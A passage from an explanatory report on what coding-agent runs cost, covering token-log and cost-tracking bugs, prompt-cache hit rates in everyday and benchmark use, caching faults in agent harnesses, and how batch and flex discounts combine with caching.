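The size of the error from a zero in the write field depends on whether the log counts the written tokens elsewhere. If it includes them in ordinary input, the calculation leaves out only the write premium, and run A comes to $2.59. If they appear nowhere, run A comes to $2.05. At a provider with no write premium, counting them as ordinary input causes no error.

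Some records don't separate cached input from other input. For *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on real programming tasks and found that Codex included cached tokens in its input count without reporting them separately. Based only on total input and output, run A could have cost anywhere from $2.10, if every input token were a cache read, to $19.06, if every one were a cache write. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did obtain cache shares for Codex in September 2026, when they ran it with an open model through another company's service, so the figure isn't missing in every setup.

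It was also hard to estimate the input from the number of turns in Codex's log, because the log recorded one completed turn per session, however much work the agent had done. Khatri had been using turn counts to pick out demanding tasks, and eight of them wrongly counted as trivial under this rule, although Codex had made between 18 and 51 tool calls on each.

Re-running a task can leave more than one attempt in the billing log. When Sowietzki and colleagues re-ran a task after a failure, the log kept both attempts, but their results file kept only the one they scored. They added up the call costs of each attempt and chose the attempt whose total matched the results file. Of 4,066 task records, 14 had more than one attempt, and in each case exactly one matched. This method gives the cost of the scored attempt, but the total cost of the experiment also includes the other attempts.

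### Bugs in cost-tracking software

Many developers leave the arithmetic to a library, which reads the token counts and looks up the prices. LiteLLM's development history shows several ways this has gone wrong.

When a provider streams a reply in pieces, more than one piece can carry usage figures, and this has led to counting errors. In April 2025, LiteLLM merged a fix that stopped later pieces from replacing Anthropic's cache counts with zeros (LiteLLM, 2025). A later fix stopped the library from counting cached tokens twice for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. CodSpeed, a service that tests how code changes affect a program's speed, lists it as merged in *fix(bedrock): avoid double-counting cache tokens in Anthropic Messages streaming usage*. Depending on the library version, the same kind of request could therefore have had its cached tokens left out or counted twice.

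Other bugs concerned the price. In January 2026 a developer proposed changing how LiteLLM (2026) charged for cached tokens in batch jobs. According to the proposal, users could be overcharged more than tenfold on requests that came mostly from the cache. CodSpeed also lists a proposed fix for LiteLLM to apply the cached-token price to models hosted by Fireworks AI.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a bug that understated costs by leaving out cache writes for requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model hosts. *fix(cost): account for OpenRouter cache write tokens* (LucasSantana-Dev, 2026) proposed a correction. On run A, an omission like this would hide $0.68 of the $2.72.

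A tracker can also give the wrong cost even when its token counts are correct. Weave, a tool from Weights & Biases for recording model calls, multiplies token counts by prices from a table that the company updates from time to time. If a provider changes a price, Weave's estimates stay out of date until the next release. Weights & Biases warns that Weave may show a cost of $0.00 for a model missing from the table. Developers can also set Weave to record only a sample of calls, and its total then covers only that sample.

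Recording a missing price as zero is particularly misleading in a comparison, because it makes the model look like the cheapest. GPT-5.5 Pro had no listed price for cached input, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left its cached cost blank.

Weave's reports also don't always show how it priced cache use. An example program from Weights & Biases calculates a project's cost by adding the cost of prompt tokens to the cost of the model's output. It has no separate figure for cache reads or writes, so readers can't tell from the total alone whether it includes the cache discount.

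### Checking the result against a bill

The best way to check a calculated cost is to compare it with the provider's own figure. LiteLLM's guide to cost discrepancies recommends comparing LiteLLM's records with the provider's dashboard separately for requests, input tokens, output tokens and cache tokens. A difference of more than about 10 percent in any category usually means that LiteLLM has miscounted some tokens, dropped them or categorized them differently from the provider. If the quantities match but the costs differ, the error is in the formula or the price table.

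It is important to count each category of tokens separately. In run A, a program that missed all the cache writes would still count 96 percent of the input tokens, well within a 10 percent tolerance, but the cost it calculated would be 25 percent too low.

Some companies, including OpenRouter, return a cost with each reply, which makes it possible to check a single run. Stenstrom and colleagues added up OpenRouter's figures for every response, including turns in which the model used a tool. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they multiplied the reported token counts by prices from a saved copy of the price list. They describe the results as measurements, not reconciled invoices.

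A per-call cost can also show how a provider counts tokens. Sowietzki and colleagues could tell that reasoning tokens were counted in addition to ordinary output tokens because their formula reproduced the logged cost of all 106,662 successful calls with complete records. However, their own software applied some of the prices in that log, so the match is better evidence that they handled the token counts correctly than that Google charged exactly those amounts.

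If the bill is reliable but the records don't separate cached input, the cache share can be worked out backwards. Let I be the amount charged for input and X the total number of input tokens. If the agent writes everything it doesn't read, then

cache share = (w − I/(pX))/(w − r).

For run A, subtracting the output cost from $2.721 leaves an input cost of I = $2.096. The input would cost pX = $14.75 at the full price, so I/(pX) = 0.142 and the cache share is (1.25 − 0.142)/(1.25 − 0.1), or 96 percent. This calculation would not have worked for Khatri, who ran Codex on a ChatGPT subscription and so had no per-token charge.

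Published results sometimes include enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) compared seven harnesses on 350 real software problems and published their formula, prices, token counts and cache shares. For the harness OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1, they report 68.7 million uncached input tokens, 8.1 million output tokens and a cache share of 92 percent, which implies about 790 million tokens read from the cache. At their prices per million tokens, the uncached input cost about $96 (at $1.40), the output $36 (at $4.40) and the cache reads $205 (at $0.26). These add up to $337, and they report $338, a difference consistent with rounding.

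Their formula has no term for cache writes. That causes no error for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in their main comparison, because Alibaba and DeepSeek charge no write premium for automatic caching. For a Claude model, the formula would leave out the write premium. Recalculating the total confirms the arithmetic but wouldn't reveal a charge that the formula omits.

An invoice often covers more than the runs in a results table, because it includes failed attempts and anything else that used the same account. In one of Sowietzki and colleagues' benchmarks, a separate model played the customer the agent had to help. That model cost $48.26 across their experiments, which they left out of the agents' costs because the simulated customer was part of the test. The usage data for that model did not include a count of cached tokens, so they reported the count as unavailable instead of assuming it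 was zero.

Missing records make a calculated cost too low. If a failed request returned no usage figures, Stenstrom and colleagues' rule was to label that system's total a lower bound and exclude the system from the comparison of cost and accuracy. All eleven systems they tested had complete cost records.

A sudden rise in calculated cost can come from a failure in caching rather than a recording error. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two versions of LiteLLM broke prompt caching in July 2026 for people who used Claude Code through one of Amazon Bedrock's interfaces. The agent's answers were unaffected. Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache in established sessions fell from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. On run A, the same fall would raise the cost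 from $3.80 to between $11.43 and $14.82 if the agent wrote the rest of the input to the cache. A calculation that assumed a normal cache share would have missed the increase in these customers' spending.

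## How much of the cache discount do real agents receive?

In a public record of everyday coding-agent use, 96 percent of the input came from the cache, the same share as in run A. The other 4 percent accounts for almost a third of the cost, because at the usual rates a token that misses the cache costs at least ten times as much as one that hits it. Most avoidable misses come after people pause for longer than the cache lifetime, and others come from faults in the agents' software.

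### Cache shares in everyday use

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex, mostly at the University of Washington. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers 52 users and 8,058 sessions. A session is one continuing conversation with an agent, which may include several requests. According to the site, the agents sent 114.2 billion input tokens, of which 109.2 billion were cache reads. Cache reads made up 95.2 percent of input tokens for Claude Code and 96.2 percent for Codex.

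When cache reads are billed at 0.1 times the base input price and cache writes at 1.25 times, reading 95.2 percent of input tokens from the cache cuts the input bill by about 84 percent. The maximum possible cut is 90 percent, so these developers' agents received most of the discount.

Repeated text still accounts for most of the bill. At list prices, cache reads made up 58.6 percent of the cost, new input 30.5 percent and output 11 percent, according to SyFI TraceLab. Much of the "new" input had also been processed before. SyFI TraceLab estimates that providers processed 6.3 times as many tokens afresh as they would have if the cache had kept everything. Keeping everything would have raised the share of input read from the cache to about 99.3 percent.

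*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of a firm that compared Claude Code with an open GLM model on its own servers, reports that 99.3 percent of Claude Opus's input tokens were cache reads. Caching cut the cost by 88.6 percent. The prompts averaged about 480,000 tokens, so each turn's new text was a tiny part of the prompt. The cache share for the GLM model was 86.4 percent.

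The model's own reply is often missing from the cache at the next turn. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude models and GPT-5.5 usually processed the previous reply again as new input, while GPT-5.4 usually read it from the cache. Run A follows the Claude pattern. If its 500-token replies were read from the cache, the run would cost $2.58 rather than $2.72.

### What a pause costs

Cache shares are higher when the agent was waiting for a tool than when it was waiting for a person. SyFI TraceLab reports 97.8 percent for turns that follow a tool result and 83.2 percent for turns that follow a user's message. Tool calls usually finish sooner than people reply. In the first version of the data, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds and nine in ten finished within 14 seconds. The median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes.

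Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses began after about five minutes without activity, and that after an hour almost every turn missed the cache. In one session, the agent worked through 27 turns with few misses, but after the user was away for ten minutes, the provider had to reprocess a large part of the conversation.

The table shows the effect on a single turn if the whole prefix has expired. It uses the median token counts for Claude in the first version of TraceLab and the Claude Opus 5 prices from run A.

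| Part of the turn | Prefix still cached | Prefix expired |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 126,180 tokens, $0.063 | None |
| Cache writes | 857 tokens, $0.005 | 127,037 tokens, $0.794 |
| Output | 252 tokens, $0.006 | 252 tokens, $0.006 |
| Total | $0.075 | $0.800 |

Even if the user typed only "yes, go ahead", the turn costs almost eleven times as much, which is more than it would cost under flat pricing.

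To estimate the total cost of such pauses, SyFI TraceLab recalculated only the turns that began with a user's message. It capped each turn's new input at the prompt's growth since the previous turn and priced the rest as cache reads.

| Agent | Observed cost | Cost if caches had survived the pauses | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $61,087 | $48,660 | 20.3% |
| Codex | $29,802 | $27,896 | 6.4% |
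| Both | $90,888 | $76,556 | 15.8% |

These costs are calculated from logged tokens at list prices, not taken from invoices. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger saving for Claude Code to its longer prompts. Claude's extra charge for cache writes also makes each cache miss more expensive.

The saving of about $14,300 is an upper bound, partly because the calculation assumes that every repeated token could have come from the cache. In the first version of the data, Codex shortened its prompt on 31 percent of the turns where the user sent a new message. A longer cache lifetime doesn't help if the harness has changed the earlier text, but the calculation still prices that text as cache reads.

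The estimate also leaves out the cost of keeping caches from expiring. A harness could send a small request just before each five-minute lifetime ends. At a read rate of 0.1, each refresh costs a tenth of the prefix's ordinary price, while letting the prefix expire costs an extra 1.15 times that price. Eleven refreshes cover about an hour and cost slightly less than one expiry. At Fable 5.2's read rate of 0.025, refreshing stays cheaper for about four hours. But the user may not come back, and then the money spent on refreshes is wasted.

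Providers could keep prefixes for longer, but they would need more storage. Zhu and colleagues simulated different cache lifetimes using the pauses in their logs. The cache share was 85.4 percent with a one-minute lifetime, about 94 percent with five minutes and 98.6 percent with one hour. Going from five minutes to an hour required about 2.7 times as much storage for waiting sessions.

The same pattern appears at a much larger scale. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), an online article, summarizes a Microsoft Research study by Liu, Qiu and colleagues of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The cache share was about 45 percent on the first model call after a user's message, 86 percent on the second and 92 to 94 percent from the third. When the model was the same before and after the user's pause, the cache share on the first call averaged 55 percent. That average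 is well below TraceLab's 83 percent, but TraceLab gives long prompts more weight, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

Changing models reduced the cache share more than pausing did. The average share fell to 8 percent after a switch, since one model can't use another's stored keys and values. Switches happened in 6.4 percent of sessions, often after errors or rate limits rather than because the user wanted a different model. Summarizing the history to shorten it also lost most of the cache.

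### What caching saves in a controlled test

Usage logs show how often caching works, but not what the same work would have cost without it. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, tested this in January 2026 with four models from three providers. Their agent searched the web repeatedly and then wrote a report to answer each question, taken from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks. Every session used a 10,000-token system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start of a prompt), and each model ran 40 sessions under each of four conditions.

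They controlled caching by inserting random identifiers, different in every request, into the prompt. In the baseline, the identifier came first and prevented all caching. The other conditions were:

- **Full context:** no identifiers, so the provider could cache everything.
- **System prompt only:** an identifier after the system prompt, so the provider could cache only the instructions.
- **Tool results excluded:** identifiers after the system prompt and after each tool result.

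The table gives the reduction in cost compared with the baseline. The second column shows the most that caching could save at each model's read rate.

| Model | Largest possible saving | Full context | System prompt only | Tool results excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 79.3% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 38.3% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
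| GPT-4o | 50% | 47.8% | 45.9% | 46.8% |

The published savings of 41 to 80 percent are for the strategy that gave each model its fastest responses. Across all combinations of model and strategy, savings ranged from 28 to 81 percent. GPT-4o saved less than GPT-5.2 mainly because its read rate was 0.5 rather than 0.1. Price doesn't explain Gemini's result, because its read rate was also 0.1. Google doesn't guarantee that automatic caching will find a match, so missed reads are a possible cause.

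The choice of caching strategy made little difference to cost for the other three models. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt being much larger than the rest of the conversation. GPT-5.2 saved 81.4 percent with only the system prompt cached, which implies that this prompt made up about 90 percent of the baseline cost.

In long coding runs, however, following the advice to cache only the system prompt would miss most of the possible savings. In run A, the first 10,000 tokens account for only 17 percent of the total input. Caching them alone would cut the cost from $15.38 to $13.18, or 14 percent, while caching the whole conversation saves 82 percent.

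That advice rests mainly on speed. Compared with no caching, GPT-4o took 30.9 percent less time to start replying when only the system prompt was cached, but 8.8 percent more when the full context was cached. Lumer and colleagues suggest that the time the provider spent storing tool results cancelled out the time saved by reading from the cache. They argue that storing text is wasted effort if other sessions won't reuse it. Within a session, however, the agent can reuse each stored result at every later turn.

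The slowdown may also be noise. In a separate test with 500-token prompts, which are too short to cache, three of the models took 10 to 18 percent longer to start replying in the caching conditions. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to variation in the providers' servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started replying 21.8 percent sooner with full-context caching, about as large an improvement as with the other strategies.

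Savings grew with the length of the system prompt. With a 50,000-token prompt, caching cut the median cost of a session from $0.253 to $0.029 for GPT-5.2 and from $0.667 to $0.080 for Claude. GPT-4o's cost fell by 54 percent, more than the 50 percent caching alone could save, so the sessions must also have differed in other ways, such as how much the model wrote. Changing the number of tool calls from 3 to 50 had little effect on the percentage saved.

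These results compare working caching with caching that the experimenters deliberately broke. They also slightly overstate the benefit of caching, because warm-up calls stored the system prompt before the measured sessions began, and Lumer and colleagues recorded those writes separately.

### Faulty caching in agent software

Some agents break their own caching by accident. Zhang and colleagues studied how often and in what ways this happens. They searched GitHub for projects that use prompt caching and chose the ten most popular general-purpose agents. A keyword search of the 148,947 changes merged into these projects found 622 that might concern caching. Three of the researchers read all 622 and identified 120 that fixed a caching fault.

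| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caching depends on a list of model names | 37 | Cline stopped caching for a Gemini model after a name change |
| Wrong token counts in the agent's reports | 23 | Cline always recorded zero cache writes for two providers |
| The harness rebuilds the prefix differently each time | 15 | Hermes-Agent reassembled its system prompt at every turn |
| A changing value in the prefix | 13 | Goose put the current time in its system prompt |
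| A cache marker that the provider doesn't accept | 10 | Nanobot sent Anthropic's marker to GPT and Gemini models |
| The same content written out in a different order or form | 10 | OpenClaw listed identical items in varying order |
| The harness edits earlier turns | 9 | OpenClaw removed old images from the conversation |
| A cache marker in the wrong place | 3 | The marker was on a message that kept changing |

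Only 12 of the 120 faults caused a crash. In 86 cases the agent gave normal answers but cost more or ran more slowly, and in 22, caching worked but the agent reported the wrong figures. A developer who tests only whether the agent completes its task would miss 90 percent of these faults. The most common fault particularly complicates comparisons between models, because the same harness may cache one model's prompts and not another's.

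Zhang and colleagues give a cost for only one fault, rebuilding the system prompt at every turn, which raised Hermes-Agent's costs by about 75 percent. On run A, the cost would rise by that much if the cache share fell from 96 to about 84 percent. They don't estimate the total cost of the 120 faults or the share of runs affected.

They also built a program, CacheLint, that looks for such faults in source code. In 571 other projects it found 32 that nobody had reported. Developers had confirmed 21 of them and fixed 18 by the time the study appeared. One was in n8n, a widely used automation tool that put a timestamp, precise to the millisecond, at the front of its system prompt. Another was in Anthropic's .NET library, which mishandled missing cache counts. The projects probably contain more faults than CacheLint found, because it can't detect those that show up only when someone compares prompts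 from different turns, which made up a fifth of the original 120.

A harness can prevent many of these faults by fixing the layout of its prompts. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Writer, the company they work for, does this. Its harness puts the tool descriptions first, then the stable instructions, then the conversation, and finally everything that changes between turns, such as the time, the list of files and the current plan. The software does not allow a cache marker after the start of that changing part.

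On one call whose prefix matched an earlier call, 99.9 percent of prompt tokens (7,876 of 7,886) came from the cache. This shows that the layout works, but not how much of the input is cached over a whole task, where each turn adds new text. Ali and colleagues priced all input tokens at the ordinary input rate, so the paper's main result, a 41 percent lower cost per task than with Writer's previous harness, comes from differences in token use, not from cache discounts.

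### Caches shared through gateways

An agent can also get cache reads for text that other customers have sent. A gateway often forwards all its customers' requests through its own account with the provider, so the provider treats them all as one customer. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KeyPooling* by sending the same text from two separate accounts. On OpenRouter, the second account received cache reads for 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. Sharing also occurred on all five open-source gateways they ran, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models, when the customers used one provider account.

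Sharing a cache between customers is a privacy problem, because one customer can find out whether another recently sent a particular text. Sun and colleagues modeled the cost of preventing this by placing the public instructions of well-known agents in front of 3,000 real chatbot conversations. Separating every customer's cache completely made the input 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added 1.7 to 2.5 percent to the input cost.

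The large penalty for full separation applies to short conversations. These averaged fewer than two requests each, so the instructions made up much of the input. In run A, having the first 10,000 tokens already in the cache would save less than 6 cents out of $2.72.

Gateways can lower the cache share too. When several provider accounts were available, three of the five open-source gateways chose one separately for each request. If those accounts have separate caches, an agent's next turn may go to an account whose cache doesn't hold its prefix.

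### Why benchmark runs differ from everyday use

Benchmarks usually run many tasks at once with the same harness, so the tasks share their system prompt and tool descriptions. Once one run has stored this text in the cache, the others can read it. Repeated attempts at the same task also share the task description, but they diverge as soon as the model gives a different reply. The table shows how much runs like run A save if the entire first prompt is already in the cache.

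| Turns | Cache share without a warm start | Cost without a warm start | Cost with a warm start | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | $0.38 | $0.32 | 15% |
| 25 | 93% | $1.07 | $1.01 | 5% |
| 50 | 96% | $2.72 | $2.66 | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | $7.90 | $7.84 | 1% |

A warm start therefore matters for short tasks but hardly at all for long ones. It can also make results depend on the order of the runs, since a later group may read text whose storage was billed to an earlier one. Lumer and colleagues waited more than 24 hours between conditions to avoid this.

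The absence of users has a larger effect. A benchmark run usually begins with one message and receives no further user input, so its cache expires only if a tool takes too long. For such runs, TraceLab's figure of 97.8 percent for turns after tool results is a better guide than its overall figure, provided that the prompts are as long as in everyday sessions.

Cache shares are often no higher in benchmarks than in everyday use, even though everyday sessions include human pauses. *TokTier* (2026) cites a cache share of 94.2 percent for Codex on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, slightly below the 96.2 percent that TraceLab found for Codex in everyday use. Zhu and colleagues point out that a benchmark task resembles a single request from a much longer working session. Each run starts with an empty conversation, and the table shows that short runs have lower cache shares even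 when caching works perfectly. Each model call on SWE-bench Pro also added more text than calls in the interactive sessions that *TokTier* examined, which lowers the share further.

Kumar and Pandey calculated the cache share for 207,489 published coding-agent runs instead of measuring it. They reconstructed the prompt at each turn and assumed that the provider cached every repeated prefix. This method avoids the inconsistent token counts in providers' records and allows a fair comparison of harness designs, but it gives the cache share an agent could have reached without expired caches, gateway problems or harness faults.

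## When can an agent use batch discounts?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all halve their prices for batch processing. An agent can use the discount if nobody is waiting for its answer, but each turn may then take an hour or more. The agent's cached prefix may expire before the next turn, and in a run with many turns, losing the cache costs more than the batch discount saves. OpenAI and Google also sell flex, which is slower than their standard service, at the same half price. Flex usually suits agents better than batch processing because it answers requests one at a time, normally within minutes.

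### Batch and flex terms

With flex, the harness sends a single request and waits for the reply as usual, but the wait is longer. The table draws on Anthropic's *Batch processing*, Google's *Batch API*, Google Cloud's *Batch inference*, OpenAI's *Flex processing* and Google's *Flex inference*. OpenAI's batch limit comes from *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing*, by the Japanese IT company Classmethod.

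| Service | Usual wait | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic batch | Under 1 hour | 24 hours |
| OpenAI batch | Not listed | 24 hours |
| Google batch (Gemini API) | Much less than 24 hours | 24 hours, as a target |
| Google batch (Google Cloud) | Within 24 hours of starting | 72 hours in the queue, then 24 hours |
| OpenAI flex | Longer than standard | 10 minutes, unless the customer raises it |
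| Google flex | 1 to 15 minutes, as a target | None listed |

The batch discount covers output as well as input, whereas caching lowers only the price of input. In a batch, Claude Opus 5 costs $2.50 per million input tokens instead of $5, and $12.50 per million output tokens instead of $25. If a batch runs out of time, Anthropic and Google Cloud don't charge for the unfinished requests.

OpenAI doesn't offer larger batch discounts for longer waits. In the forum thread *Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*, a user proposed 25 percent off for answers within 16 hours and 75 percent off within several days. Another user recommended flex to people who want their answers sooner.

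### One batch per turn

Each prompt depends on the previous reply, so a batch can hold only one turn of a given run. Run A has 50 turns, so it needs 50 batches, one after another. The run takes about two days if each batch takes an hour, and 50 days if each takes 24 hours. On Google Cloud, a batch can queue for three days and then run for another day, so the worst case is 200 days.

Agents that use only tools on the provider's servers are an exception. Anthropic runs web searches, page downloads and code execution itself, and the model can use these tools many times within one batched request. A research agent that only searches and reads might therefore finish in a single batch. If it reaches the limit on rounds of tool use, Anthropic returns the unfinished work and the harness continues it in another request. A coding agent that edits and tests files on the customer's machines can't work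 this way, because it needs the harness to run each command.

Customers can also have Anthropic run the whole agent through a service called Managed Agents. Anthropic offers no batch discount there, on the grounds that these sessions are interactive.

### Advancing many runs together

Researchers who test an agent usually have hundreds of runs, and they can put one turn from each run into the same batch. For 500 tasks, the first batch contains 500 opening prompts. When the replies arrive, the harness runs the tools for every run, builds the next prompts and submits the second batch. At an hour per batch, 500 runs like run A would take two days, the same time as a single run.

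The longest run determines how long the evaluation takes. If most runs end by turn 50 but a few need 150 turns, the evaluation needs 150 batches, and the last 100 contain requests from only those few runs. Slow requests also delay each batch, since Anthropic releases the results only when every request has finished or 24 hours have passed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's guide *Batch Mode*, Inspect can automatically collect individual model requests and send them to the provider in batches. The guide recommends this for evaluations with few sequential steps, such as a set of questions whose answers a second model scores. Agent tasks can take many hours or days in this mode.

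Batches can also be too small or too large. Google Cloud advises against batches of fewer than 1,000 requests, because fixed overhead takes up most of their running time. A benchmark of 350 problems, such as Claw-SWE-Bench, reaches 1,000 requests per batch only if researchers attempt each problem at least three times, and the batches shrink as runs finish. Anthropic limits a batch to 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes. At about four bytes per token, the last prompt of run A is about 430 kilobytes, so a batch could hold just under 600 prompts of that size.

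### Work that needs only one request

Batch processing is much easier to use for grading finished runs. Suppose researchers want a model to read 500 transcripts and check each for cheating. No request depends on another, so they can submit all 500 at once and have the results within a day.

A transcript of run A with some grading instructions comes to about 110,000 tokens. If the grader writes 1,000 tokens in reply, grading one transcript with Claude Opus 5 costs 57.5 cents at standard prices and about 29 cents in a batch. Grading 500 such transcripts costs $287.50 at standard prices and $143.75 in a batch. Caching would save only about 1 percent, because only the short instructions repeat from one transcript to the next.

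Caching at standard prices can be cheaper than a batch if the researchers ask several separate questions about each transcript. With five questions and no cache reads, a batch costs as much as 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 transcripts of ordinary input. At standard prices with caching, the first request writes the transcript to the cache and the other four read it, which costs as much as 1.25 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.65 transcripts.

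### How the discounts combine

Caching and batching together can cut the price of repeated text by 95 percent or more, but only for some models. The table gives list prices from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cache read | Input in a batch | Cache read in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
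| GPT-4.1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | None listed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December 2026) | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.0375 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Anthropic applies the batch discount to cache reads and writes on all its models, and OpenAI does so on its recent ones. OpenAI lists no batch price for cached text on several older models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. Repeated text on GPT-4.1 therefore costs twice as much in a batch as it would from the cache at standard prices.

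Google's terms vary by model. In its price list, batching halves the price of cache reads for Gemini 3.8 Flash but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google Cloud combines the batch and cache discounts on "supported" models from Gemini 3 onwards, but on Gemini 2.5 a cached token gets only the cache discount. According to Google's batch guide, cache hits are billed at the standard caching rate. This matches the listed price for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the model's entry in the price list is a better guide to what an agent will be charged.

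With perfect caching, run A would cost $1.08 on Gemini 3.1 Pro at standard prices and $0.83 at batch prices. The saving is 24 percent rather than 50 because cache reads, which get no batch discount, make up more than half of the standard cost.

Cache reads aren't guaranteed in a batch, even if the provider lists a price for them. Anthropic provides them on a "best-effort" basis, since it may process a batch's requests at the same time and in any order. If two requests start together, neither can read a prefix that the other hasn't finished storing. Anthropic reports that customers typically see hit rates between 30 and 98 percent, and it advises them to send a steady stream of requests so that cache entries don't expire after five minutes.

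Customers can choose how long Google's explicit caches last, and requests in a Gemini API batch can use them. But Google Cloud doesn't support explicit caches in batches, and Google has dropped them altogether from Gemini 4 Argon onwards. They also suit fixed documents better than agents, whose prefix grows at every turn.

### Run A at four prices

On Claude Opus 5, the two discounts give run A four possible prices:

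| | No caching | Perfect caching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $15.38 | $2.72 |
| Batch | $7.69 | $1.36 |

Caching alone saves 82 percent and batching alone saves 50 percent. Together they save 91 percent, but only if each batch returns before the cached prefix needed for the next turn expires. With Anthropic's default cache lifetime, each turn would have to start within five minutes of the previous one. Anthropic says that most batches finish within an hour, which doesn't guarantee that the next turn can start in time.

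The next table shows what run A costs in batches when caching works only some of the time, assuming the agent writes to the cache everything it doesn't read from it.

| Cache share in the batches | Cost of run A |
|---|---|
| 0% | $9.53 |
| 30% | $6.99 |
| 50% | $5.29 |
| 80% | $2.75 |
| 90% | $1.90 |
| 96% | $1.36 |

Batching costs less than the standard cached price of $2.72 only if the cache share stays above about 80 percent. If every prefix expires between turns, the run costs $9.53, 3.5 times that price. Turning caching off avoids the write premium, but the run still costs $7.69.

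Cheaper cache reads make batching harder to justify. On Claude Opus 5, an uncached input token in a batch costs five times as much as a cache read at standard prices. On Claude Fable 5.2, where a cache read costs 0.025 times the standard input price, it costs 20 times as much. The cache share that run A needs to break even in a batch then rises to 87 percent.

Anthropic's one-hour cache lifetime could cover batches that take up to an hour. If every batch returned in time, run A would cost $1.56. The run would cost $15.06 if every batch took slightly too long, almost as much as with no discount of any kind, because one-hour cache writes cost twice the ordinary input price before the batch discount.

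Whether an uncached batch is worthwhile for a given turn depends on how much of the prompt is repeated. Let P be the number of prefix tokens, N the number of new input tokens and O the number of output tokens. With p and q as the standard input and output prices, the uncached batch is cheaper than a standard request with caching when

(0.5 − r)P < (w − 0.5)N + 0.5(q/p)O.

In run A, which adds 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per turn, an uncached batch request is cheaper than a cached standard request only when the prefix is shorter than about 6,900 tokens. The prefix reaches 10,000 tokens at turn 2, so the batch request is cheaper only for the first turn. At turn 50, the standard request costs 7.8 cents and the batch request costs 27.6 cents.

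An agent that writes much more per turn can save more by batching, because caching doesn't lower the price of output. With 10,000 output tokens per turn and the same 2,000 new input tokens, the uncached batch remains cheaper until the prefix reaches about 66,000 tokens. This could apply to an agent that reasons at length but keeps little of it in the conversation.

### Flex for agents

Flex avoids most of this problem because the wait between turns is shorter. Google recommends it for agents whose next call depends on the output of the previous one. At Google's target of 1 to 15 minutes per request, run A would take 50 minutes to 12.5 hours, excluding tool time.

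The cache can still expire during the longer waits. Schmid estimates that Google's automatic caching lasts "a few minutes", which is shorter than many of the waits that flex allows. OpenAI keeps caches for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models, so they are less likely to expire during a wait. OpenAI also applies cache discounts on top of the flex price, so with perfect caching run A would cost $5.44 on GPT-6 Astra at standard prices and $2.72 with flex. These figures are calculated from list prices, not measured in an agent evaluation that used flex.

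The lower price comes with less reliable service. Both companies may reject a flex request when capacity is short. Google may also drop one it has already accepted, to make room for customers paying the standard price. Flex requests also count towards Google's ordinary rate limits, so a large evaluation can't send as many at once as it could in a batch. According to Classmethod, OpenAI gives batches a separate, larger limit. Google lists Argon as the only Gemini 4 model that supports flex.

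OpenAI doesn't charge for requests it rejects for lack of capacity, but the harness has to try again. Both companies suggest falling back to the standard service if flex remains unavailable, so one run can contain turns at two prices. If a tenth of the run, measured by cost at standard prices, went through the standard service, the overall discount would be 45 percent instead of 50. To calculate the cost correctly, the harness has to record which service answered each request.

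## Do published benchmark costs include the discounts?

Some published costs include the cache discount and some don't, so the same run could appear as $15 on one leaderboard and under $3 on another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) charged the full input price even for an agent that used caching. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), which compares agents for scientific research, counted cache discounts, and so did Claw-SWE-Bench (Zheng and colleagues). Artificial Analysis (2026) added cached input to its cost figures in June 2026. IB², the office-work benchmark from an earlier section, also prices cache writes separately. None of these is known to count the batch discount, and AstaBench explicitly excludes it.

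| Benchmark | Cache reads | Cache writes | Batch discount | Whose cache share | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | Full input price | Full input price | No | None needed | 24 September 2025 |
| AstaBench | Discounted | No rule found | Excluded | The agent's own | Frozen copy of LiteLLM's price list |
| Artificial Analysis | Discounted | No separate term in the formula | No rule found | The model's typical share | Current list prices |
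| Claw-SWE-Bench | Discounted | Ordinary input price | No rule found | The agent's own | Fixed for the whole study |
| IB² | Discounted | Own prices for five-minute and one-hour writes | No rule found | The agent's own | Saved price list, or OpenRouter's charges |

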